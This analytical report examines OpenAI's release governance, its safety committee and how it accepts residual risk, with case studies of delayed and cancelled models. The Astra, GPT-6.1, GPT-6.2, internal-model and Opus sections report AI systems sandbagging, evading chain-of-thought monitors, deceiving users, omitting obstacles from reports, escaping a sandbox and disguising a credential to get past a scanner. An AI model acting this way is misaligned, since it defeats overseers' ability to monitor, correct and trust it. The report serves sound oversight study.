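It is not publicly clear whether the DSB still exists. Neither company appears to have announced its end, and Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. OpenAI's published release process now goes through its Safety Advisory Group and chief executive, with no stated role for a joint panel. OpenAI has since added a board-level Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees that process but does not replace the two companies' joint check through the DSB.

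The board's formal power over releases predates the committee. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI's December 2023 guidelines said the advisory group would send its recommendations to both Altman and the board, Altman and his leadership team could decide on a release, and the board could reverse their decision.

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and recommend improvements to the full board (Fortune, 2024). Altman was one of its first members. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

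Descriptions of the committee's power vary:

- OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that the SSC will "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. It doesn't make clear whether the committee can do this without the rest of the board.
- Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated in 2025 that the committee could stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
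- Kolter himself said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", in an interview for O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*.

A request is weaker than an order, though Kolter may have been speaking loosely, since he also said the committee would keep the authority it already had. The difference would matter if a chief executive refused a delay, because if the committee can only request one, it needs the full board to enforce it.

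The committee's remit is wider than the Safety Advisory Group's. Kolter said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including users' mental health. The committee could therefore consider a finding about emotional dependence, which OpenAI's framework does not track, but only if someone reported the finding to it.

### Under the OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, including the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

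The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Critics writing as Not For Private Gain (2026) count 20 concessions across the two agreements. They think the most important is that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. That could make a costly delay easier to defend, but it doesn't give directors any more information about when a delay is needed.

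Delaware also required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, to stay off the corporation's board. OpenAI had a year to comply, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend all the corporation's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. This reduces the conflict of interest only for Kolter, because the committee's other three members also sat on the OpenAI board when O'Brien interviewed him.

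Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee did review the criteria and test results for OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. OpenAI announced the review four days after releasing a preview of the model and did not say whether the review came before the release. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. It did not credit the SSC with the delay, and its safety overview for the launch does not mention the committee. So there is no publicly known case of the committee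 stopping or delaying a release.

That record is consistent with a committee that influences launches out of public view, since executives who expect an objection may fix the problem before the meeting. It is equally consistent with a committee that has approved everything it was shown. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing, a year late if necessary, how many launches the committee reviewed and how many it delayed or changed.

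The committee gained technical expertise in September 2026, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views is unlikely to treat a safety briefing as a formality. He also asks people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which a confidential committee rarely provides.

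### Hearing in time

A board can stop only what it is told about in time. The former directors complained that they received no notice of ChatGPT, got an inaccurate report about the GPT-4 enhancements, and learned of the India test too late to prevent it. A stronger veto would have helped in these cases only if the directors had also found out sooner.

An honest process can also fail because of timing. If a safety committee meets every 30 days and testers report a critical finding ten days before a launch, there is only a one-in-three chance that a regular meeting falls before the launch. This assumes the finding is equally likely to arrive at any point between meetings. Otherwise, the committee depends on someone to call a special meeting, and the executives preparing the launch may be the only people who know that it needs one.

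Directors can still reverse a release, but by then customers may have built products on the model and some users may have been harmed. A board that would have agreed to a two-week delay may hesitate to shut down a service with millions of users.

Kolter's right to attend the corporation's board meetings solves only part of this problem. He can learn what the corporation's directors learn, but the chief executive normally makes the release decision before it reaches either board. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership also briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the people who want approval prepare much of the evidence. The committee's regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security staff gives it some chance of noticing an omission. In October 2026, three dismissed researchers also wrote to it directly.

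The committee's power to approve launch criteria depends less on timely briefings. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve a framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". If those criteria are precise, the committee can decide in advance what should stop a release without hearing about every finding. It would still need to hear promptly whenever somebody waived a criterion or decided that a launch did not need review, as allegedly happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

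OpenAI could again send the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to directors and the chief executive at the same time, as in the 2023 guidelines, and require a set number of days between the recommendation and launch. This would delay urgent releases somewhat and give directors a lot of technical material to read. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

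## Accepting residual risk: releasing with known failures

Most AI models reach the public with known failures, so someone has to decide which failures the company can tolerate. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named authority to release despite a known residual risk. A useful record describes the failure, how often it happens, how much harm it could do and which safeguards already work. It also sets a date or event at which that authority must reconsider the decision.

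It is easy to confuse acceptance with other ways of handling a failure. Suppose the invented voice assistant still imitates the radio presenter in one of every 3,000 attempts:

- A fix removes the failure or makes it rarer. The company then has less risk to accept, or none.
- A waiver lifts a rule for one release. An executive can waive a limit on voice imitation without ever estimating the harm, and can accept a risk that no rule prohibits.
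- Disclosure tells outsiders about the failure. OpenAI published many of GPT-4's remaining failures in 2023, but a list of failures doesn't tell readers who judged them tolerable, or why.
- Silence means that the product ships with the ticket still open. Listeners face the same fraud as they would after a signed decision, but nobody has weighed the risk and nobody has to answer for it.

### Signatures in other fields

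In the US military, the size of a risk determines who can accept it. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a briefing on the safety standard of that name, explains that engineers combine severity and probability into four risk levels: Low, Medium, Serious and High. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. A Serious risk goes to a more senior programme executive officer, and a High risk to the chief acquisition executive of the service concerned. A lower estimate of probability can therefore move the decision to someone more junior, who may also be more directly responsible for meeting the schedule.

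The programme manager must document the acceptance before exposing people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. The acceptance covers one configuration of the system under one set of conditions. If the risk rises or a new hazard appears, an official with the right authority must accept the resulting risk before exposure continues.

Because of this rule, the 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk". That edition separates the risk at a particular event, such as a test, from the programme's target level of risk. Officials sign for the system as it is on the day, so a safeguard counts only once it has been installed and verified. By contrast, the Safeguards Report that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads can cover planned safeguards.

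Sometimes the only alternative to accepting a newly discovered risk is grounding the fleet, which Gill describes as generally unacceptable to the forces. The official should then set a deadline for funding and installing a fix. In the meantime, operators get warning signs, new procedures, training and protective equipment.

In US government computer security, the signatory is called the authorising official. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* describes someone with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Agencies rate systems as low, moderate or high impact, and the official decides whether to authorise a system based on documents called the authorisation package. By signing, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country, according to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy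 of the relevant security control. The Aerospace Corporation's guidance for space systems adds that these officials must be federal employees and are accountable for accepting the risk.

Agencies choose how often to renew an authorisation. Some replace the end date with regular reviews, an arrangement that Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* describes. At each review, the official decides whether the risk is still acceptable and acknowledges it again. NIST (2016) also allows particular events to prompt a review.

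ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, leaves the scale for judging risk to the manufacturer. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, says that senior management sets the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company documents the results in a report before it sells the device. The manufacturer can weigh a remaining risk against the medical benefit, so a defibrillator that sometimes burns the skin may still be worth having. But European rules require manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), so a large benefit doesn't excuse them from making an easy fix.

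The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* warns that several small risks can combine into a large one, and gives the example of a single control meant to contain two independent risks. Acceptance under this standard has no fixed expiry date, but the manufacturer has to keep monitoring whether its controls work, and problems reported by hospitals can lead it to reconsider its judgement.

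### OpenAI's written test

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff assess residual risk by the scale and probability of harm, given the safeguards in place. If the risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not release the model until further measures reduce it enough. If the risk is within those levels, the company may release the model but must document why it considers the risk acceptable.

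OpenAI applies safety margins because its tests may understate what a model can do. It treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later get more from the model with better tools or techniques. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, as with Astra in August 2026.

The framework's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion defines which harms count as severe, but OpenAI doesn't specify what probability of such a harm is acceptable. Two executives could agree that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and still disagree about whether to release it. OpenAI does not yet estimate severity or probability for harmful manipulation.

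The written justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. For the voice assistant, one such condition might be that imitations become convincing enough to fool the presenter's family. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for acceptance "has been materially undermined". More training or a serious incident could provide such grounds. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether to update the report, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

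OpenAI's framework does not require the company to withdraw or restrict a model during the reassessment. Under the military rules, someone would have to accept the higher risk before the system could stay in use. The military also has more senior people decide on larger risks. OpenAI's framework refers to Appendix B, under which the chief executive or a designated person decides regardless of the size of the risk.

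### Fifty successes a month

Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 2,000 gets a prohibited answer out of a model, and users make a million attempts a month. That gives 500 successes. If monitoring stops 90% of them, 50 a month get through.

The figure of 50 depends on several assumptions, and each row of this table changes one of them:

| What the signatory learns | Successes that get through each month |
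|---|---|
| The original figures are right | 50 |
| A fifth of the successes come through a connection that the monitor cannot interrupt | 140 |
| Testers saw one success in only 2,000 tries, so the true rate could be as high as 4.7 in 2,000 | Up to about 240 |
| Prompts that fool the model often fool the monitor too, so it stops only half of the successes | 250 |
| One attempt in 100 uses a shared prompt that works half the time | About 550 |

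Monitoring can have gaps in practice. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned actions, meaning actions the user did not intend, but cannot automatically pause some requests sent through its developer interface. The monitoring also runs while Astra works, so Astra can do harm before the system intervenes.

The signatory also needs to know who gets the 50 answers and what they can do with them. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps. If so, 50 answers to one persistent person are more dangerous than one answer each to 50 curious people. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so OpenAI's testers check how well a jailbroken model can still write exploits before rating severity. The signatory should also ask whether people could get the same help elsewhere, whether the company can identify and ban those who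 succeed, and how fast the number of attempts is growing.

An executive could reasonably accept 50 prohibited answers a month if they are obscene poems, and set a date to check the figure again. If the answers help people steal passwords, the company can estimate the losses and compare them with the cost of a better monitor.

That comparison breaks down if one success could help someone kill thousands of people. Fifty a month is 600 a year. Let *q* be the chance that any one success leads to such an attack. If the successes are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

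1 − (1 − *q*)^600

This is 0.06% if *q* is one in a million, 5.8% if it is one in 10,000 and 45% if it is one in 1,000. Testers can't measure *q* directly, because they would have to let the attack happen. Experts can study parts of the problem, such as whether beginners succeed at the laboratory work, but their estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100.

If *q* were one in 10,000, the company could allow only about eight successes a month to keep the yearly risk to 1%. The monitor would then have to stop more than 98% of successes, instead of 90%. *q* is so uncertain that even that target could be far too loose. The signatory would do better to remove the dangerous ability, or limit it to a few vetted users, than to accept a risk because of an estimate that only looks precise.

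### GPT-6 Astra and its unreadable reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one of the known failures made the model harder to monitor. Like other reasoning models, Astra writes working notes, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A second model can read these notes for signs of misconduct. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the chain of thought's monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what the model has done, and said it took the decrease very seriously.

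In ordinary tests, Astra wrote shorter notes than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that saw both notes and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, though a monitor that saw only actions did better.

Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought on request. When the chain of thought ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions about what to write in it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

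The most worrying result concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the notes caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. This is a problem for every later release decision, because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

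The UK AI Security Institute also tested how much Astra could do without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve, with a 50% success rate, competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was less than four minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

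OpenAI's main reason for releasing Astra anyway was that Astra behaved better than Sol. In simulated office work under the default instructions, Astra caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for Sol. In the hardest hacking tests, Sol attacked a decoy outside its assigned task in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI also stressed that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. For the launch, OpenAI extended its monitoring of notes and actions to customers' use of Astra with tools.

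This is a reasonable argument, and the office and decoy results don't depend on Astra's notes, because the tests measured its actions. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test would get the same scores, and reading its notes was one of the best ways to detect this. So the fall in monitorability weakens a safeguard and also the evidence OpenAI offered to offset that fall. BSI's warning about using one control for two risks applies here too.

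Astra also concealed things without being told to. When OpenAI instructed it to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its notes, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks. The same monitor had caught every attack when OpenAI didn't mention it. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all. In another test, OpenAI ordered Astra to sabotage the company's systems in secret. Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented this as a permitted experiment. Even a specialised monitor with full access failed to flag it.

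It is not publicly known who accepted this risk. In the system card, OpenAI cites "OpenAI leadership's determination", informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Under Appendix B, "leadership" means the chief executive or a designated person. But this determination appears in the chapter on biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI defends the fall in monitorability in a separate chapter, where it says only that the alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model".

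OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This could serve as a criterion for stopping a release, but OpenAI did not publish the limit, so the next model could be harder to monitor than Astra and still pass. The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework don't provide a clear cutoff either, because Astra's results fit parts of both Tier 1 and Tier 2. Tier 1 covers deception in narrow, heavily prompted tests, and Tier 2 covers a model that can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

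Some of the sharpest warnings came from OpenAI's own staff, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Technical staff member Tomek Korbak was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability because chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Micah Carroll, who worked on preparedness for self-improving AI, urged developers to agree on shared limits to avoid a race to the bottom. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI announced Astra's rollout about a day later, according to The Stack.

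None of these remarks was a call to withhold Astra, and OpenAI had already delayed parts of its development to strengthen protections. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Gonzales (2026) concludes that businesses may need their own logs, access controls and human approvals if they cannot rely on a model's notes as an audit trail. Leaving these safeguards to businesses passes some of the residual risk to customers, who know much less about the model than OpenAI does.

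### A similar choice at Anthropic

Anthropic accepted a related weakness when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The details come from a humorous blog post, gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), which says Anthropic reported that the model could bypass automated monitors, misrepresent the results of its tools and sabotage internal code. Anthropic also found sandbagging and signs that the model internally registered when it was being tested without mentioning it. The company still judged the overall risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible.

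Both companies relied on a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Each released a model that could get around some oversight, on the grounds that there was little sign it would cause serious harm on its own initiative. Anthropic gave an overall level of risk, which outsiders can dispute. OpenAI mostly compared Astra with Sol, which is an easy standard to meet given how often Sol attacked the decoy.

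Anthropic could also point to the limits of its models' capabilities. METR reviewed a later Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of those limits. OpenAI could hardly make the same argument about a model it rates Critical for cybersecurity.

### Signing for other people's risks

The main objection to risk acceptance is that the people who sign off on a risk seldom suffer the harm, and that those who might suffer it never agreed to the risk. The first claim is mostly right. AI executives would share in a worldwide catastrophe, but they stand to gain far more from a launch than almost anyone else. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the damage and gets none of the revenue from the model. An honest executive might find 50 successful attacks a month tolerable when the hospital's director would not.

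Requiring consent from everyone at risk is harder. No government asks every pedestrian before it allows a new car on the road. If any one person could block a technology, almost none would be released, including those that would protect the people blocking them.

But other fields have found partial substitutes for getting consent from everyone at risk. Patients who bear the risks of a medical device usually also get its benefits, and most can refuse it. US government systems expose people to risks they can't refuse, but the official who authorises a system is at least a public employee who must answer for the decision.

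In the military, a user representative must formally concur on behalf of the people exposed before an official accepts a Serious or High risk. For tests and demonstrations, this representative comes from the command or agency responsible for those people, according to NDIA (2015), a briefing from a US defence industry association. The representative must also hold a rank equivalent to the official's, so a general cannot rely on a captain's agreement. Gill calls the concurrence a recommendation, because the official can still refuse a risk that the users were willing to take.

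People outside OpenAI had no comparable role in the Astra decision. The company published the system card on the day it announced the release, without giving the public a chance to object. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model, but OpenAI did not describe the institute's agreement as a condition of release. Under EU rules, the developer itself must determine whether a model's risks are acceptable.

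The objection is therefore weak when the likely victims are informed users who can stop using the product, but strong when one successful attack could harm thousands of people who have never used it. In the second case, a developer could adapt the military's rule by seeking agreement from a national cybersecurity agency or a body that represents hospitals. Choosing the representative would be contentious and the review could delay a launch, but the company would have to explain its reasoning to someone who gains nothing from the release.

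## Releases postponed or cancelled after testing

When a launch slips, a developer can nearly always find a safety reason to give. The engineers may not have finished, there may be too few chips to run the product, or a competitor may have just released something better, but "we are running more safety tests" sounds more responsible than any of these. It is therefore worth being strict about when a finding caused a delay. Four things should be true:

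1. The developer had planned a launch.
2. Testers produced a result before the plan changed.
3. The developer then postponed, restricted or cancelled the launch.
4. The result explains the change better than any rival explanation.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose testers find that the invented voice assistant imitates a radio presenter, and the repair takes two weeks. If the servers for the launch are also running three weeks late, the finding doesn't delay the launch, although it would have if the servers had been ready. Outsiders seldom know about the servers, but they can look at whether the developer spent the extra time on the failure, what it lost by waiting, and whether it launched similar products that didn't have the failure.

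### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. It released Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so the best evidence of a plan is what it told officials. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Without the original date, nobody outside the company can say how long the delay was. The finding can account for at most 27 days of the delay, because Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI announced the finding on 7 August.

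After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden its research systems. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training and could have caused part of the launch delay even if the August tests had been reassuring. OpenAI was also slowing down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. At a security conference that same week, staff member Michael Dalton said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

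The two sequences of events are easy to mix up:

| Date in 2026 | Astra's release | Training |
|---|---|---|
| July | No public date | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical capability | Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules stops |
| 18 August | Still no public date | The largest planned run is on hold, and many Astra jobs remain paused |
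| 28 August | Still no public date | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient | Some small experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | Astra goes to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users over the following days | |

The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so it has little to do with the September launch.

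Several facts suggest that the August finding was a cause of the delay. OpenAI used the time to address the danger it had found. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI also stood to lose money by waiting. According to Fortune (2026), the company was counting on income from AI for cyber defence and expected Dali Rajic, its new chief revenue officer, to concentrate on those sales.

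A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay, partly because the finding would have made any shortage worse. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models covered. OpenAI had also promised to let government agencies test Astra, which may have taken some of the time.

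The finding probably delayed Astra by between a few days and 27 days. The formal Critical rating made little further difference because OpenAI had already done the work it requires when the company settled on the rating, two days before launch.

The published test results compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows below measure hacking ability and were reported in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The last two measure how the models behaved and come from OpenAI.

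| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Solving a second set of exploit tasks (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Refusing cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Going after a decoy target outside the assigned task | 56% | 0% |

On these jailbreak tests, Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests and Astra 8.5%. That is a large improvement, though Astra could do more damage than Sol if an attacker jailbroke it.

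None of these figures measures the effect of the delay. To measure it, OpenAI would have to run the same jailbreaks on the 7 August and 3 September versions of Astra. Much of the gap between Sol and Astra may come from earlier work, since OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, including changes to its initial training data.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same decoy test, so the size of the improvement depends on which figure one uses. Six days after the launch, OpenAI explained in a note added to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

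### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, the head of safety, described two problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model followed its operators' instructions too loosely, and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception", for example by hiding what it had or had not done during a task (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive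 behavior*).

This is the clearest case in the public record of a finding stopping a launch. The planned release month, the test result and the cancellation are all documented, and the person responsible for safety explained the decision on the record. Gangwar notes that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day, so it also gave up a good opportunity.

OpenAI probably did not hold the model back merely because it was too soon for an update. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before, but the company still went on to release other models in the 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale by November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

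A chip shortage fits this pattern better, because Astra models are more expensive. In the next series, OpenAI charged four times as much for Astra's output as for Sol's. But saying that its model deceives people would be an odd excuse for a company short of chips, especially one preparing to sell shares to the public.

It is less clear how the finding stopped the launch, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained how it reached the decision. Deception and exceeding instructions are not tracked categories under the Preparedness Framework, so a bad result on either does not by itself trigger a review by the Safety Advisory Group.

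The finding may have affected the release decision through the model's cyber rating. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that safeguards for models with Astra's hacking ability must address both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody authorised. It added that such models need "a very high standard for alignment". GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI would presumably have rated it Critical as well. A model that exceeds its instructions and then hides having done so would fail that standard, and the framework forbids releasing a Critical model without sufficient safeguards.

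Alternatively, the model may have failed the alignment tests that OpenAI introduced as a check on Astra models before wide use by staff. A model that failed them would presumably be unfit for customers too. Or Jain may have persuaded the chief executive, without any rule requiring either of them to act.

The first explanation seems the most likely, but it matters which is right. A framework that required the cancellation should also stop the next model that behaves the same way, whereas one executive's sensible choice doesn't bind the next executive. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that OpenAI had some standard in mind, but outsiders don't know what it was or how far short the model fell. A cancelled model also has no launch-day system card, so the public can learn more about the failures of the models OpenAI releases than about those of the one it held back.

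### What OpenAI fixed in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1. The summary at the front of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) doesn't show whether the company had repaired the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, because it compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra on sale.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary on the card, gives the summary's main points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra, the similar scores imply that OpenAI reversed most of the decline. OpenAI could have repaired GPT-6.1 or built GPT-6.2 from an earlier version. The second would be less reassuring, because the company might never learn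 what caused the problem.

Failing to mention an obstacle is a milder form of the concealment that helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1. For example, an agent might report that it has finished a customer's accounts without mentioning that it couldn't open two of the files. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 anyway, so its standard evidently allows a model to get somewhat worse at reporting obstacles. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

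Mowshowitz argues that even unchanged scores are bad news, for two reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour. More capable models also need to behave better because they can do more harm. Both points are sound, although the second applies only if the tests did not also get harder.

The card reports one repair. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well, so it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz calls this a partial fix.

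Outside testing by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, led to another repair. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its first findings on 30 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version, running without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and one of these, also running without the classifiers, refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

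Versions with the full safeguards had always refused these requests, so customers would probably have been protected even without the repair. OpenAI still fixed a weakness in one layer within about a week, and announced no change to the launch date. Many severe findings may be fixed like this, without a delay that outsiders could study. Outsiders know about this one only because SecureBio published its dates.

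### A model withdrawn from staff

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, then withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the model had misbehaved in ways that the tests before internal release had missed.

In one case, OpenAI had the model take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly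 closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the code ran. It wrote in its notes, and told the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

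OpenAI's older safeguards checked one action at a time, and each of these steps might have looked harmless on its own. While staff access was paused, the company built tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

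That last judgement is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did no damage. A reviewer would call this minor if they rated severity by what happened, but might not if they rated it by what could have happened. A replay also can't show that the model has improved in every situation where it once misbehaved, because the model may act differently each time.

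OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time. The case easily meets the test, except that the model was already in use. OpenAI stopped something it had planned, for reasons it described in detail, and no customers were waiting. But pre-release testing hadn't stopped the model. Staff found the problems because OpenAI had started with a small group and monitored what happened, so the pause is better evidence for monitoring than for a release gate.

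### Weights that nobody can recall

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can't switch it off or force users to install a fix. Chief executive Sam Altman gave this as a reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

OpenAI had expected to release its open-source model early that summer but postponed it twice, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The first delay, in June, doesn't sound like a response to a safety problem, since Altman hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing". When OpenAI postponed the launch again in July, about a week at most before the new date, Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long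 they would take.

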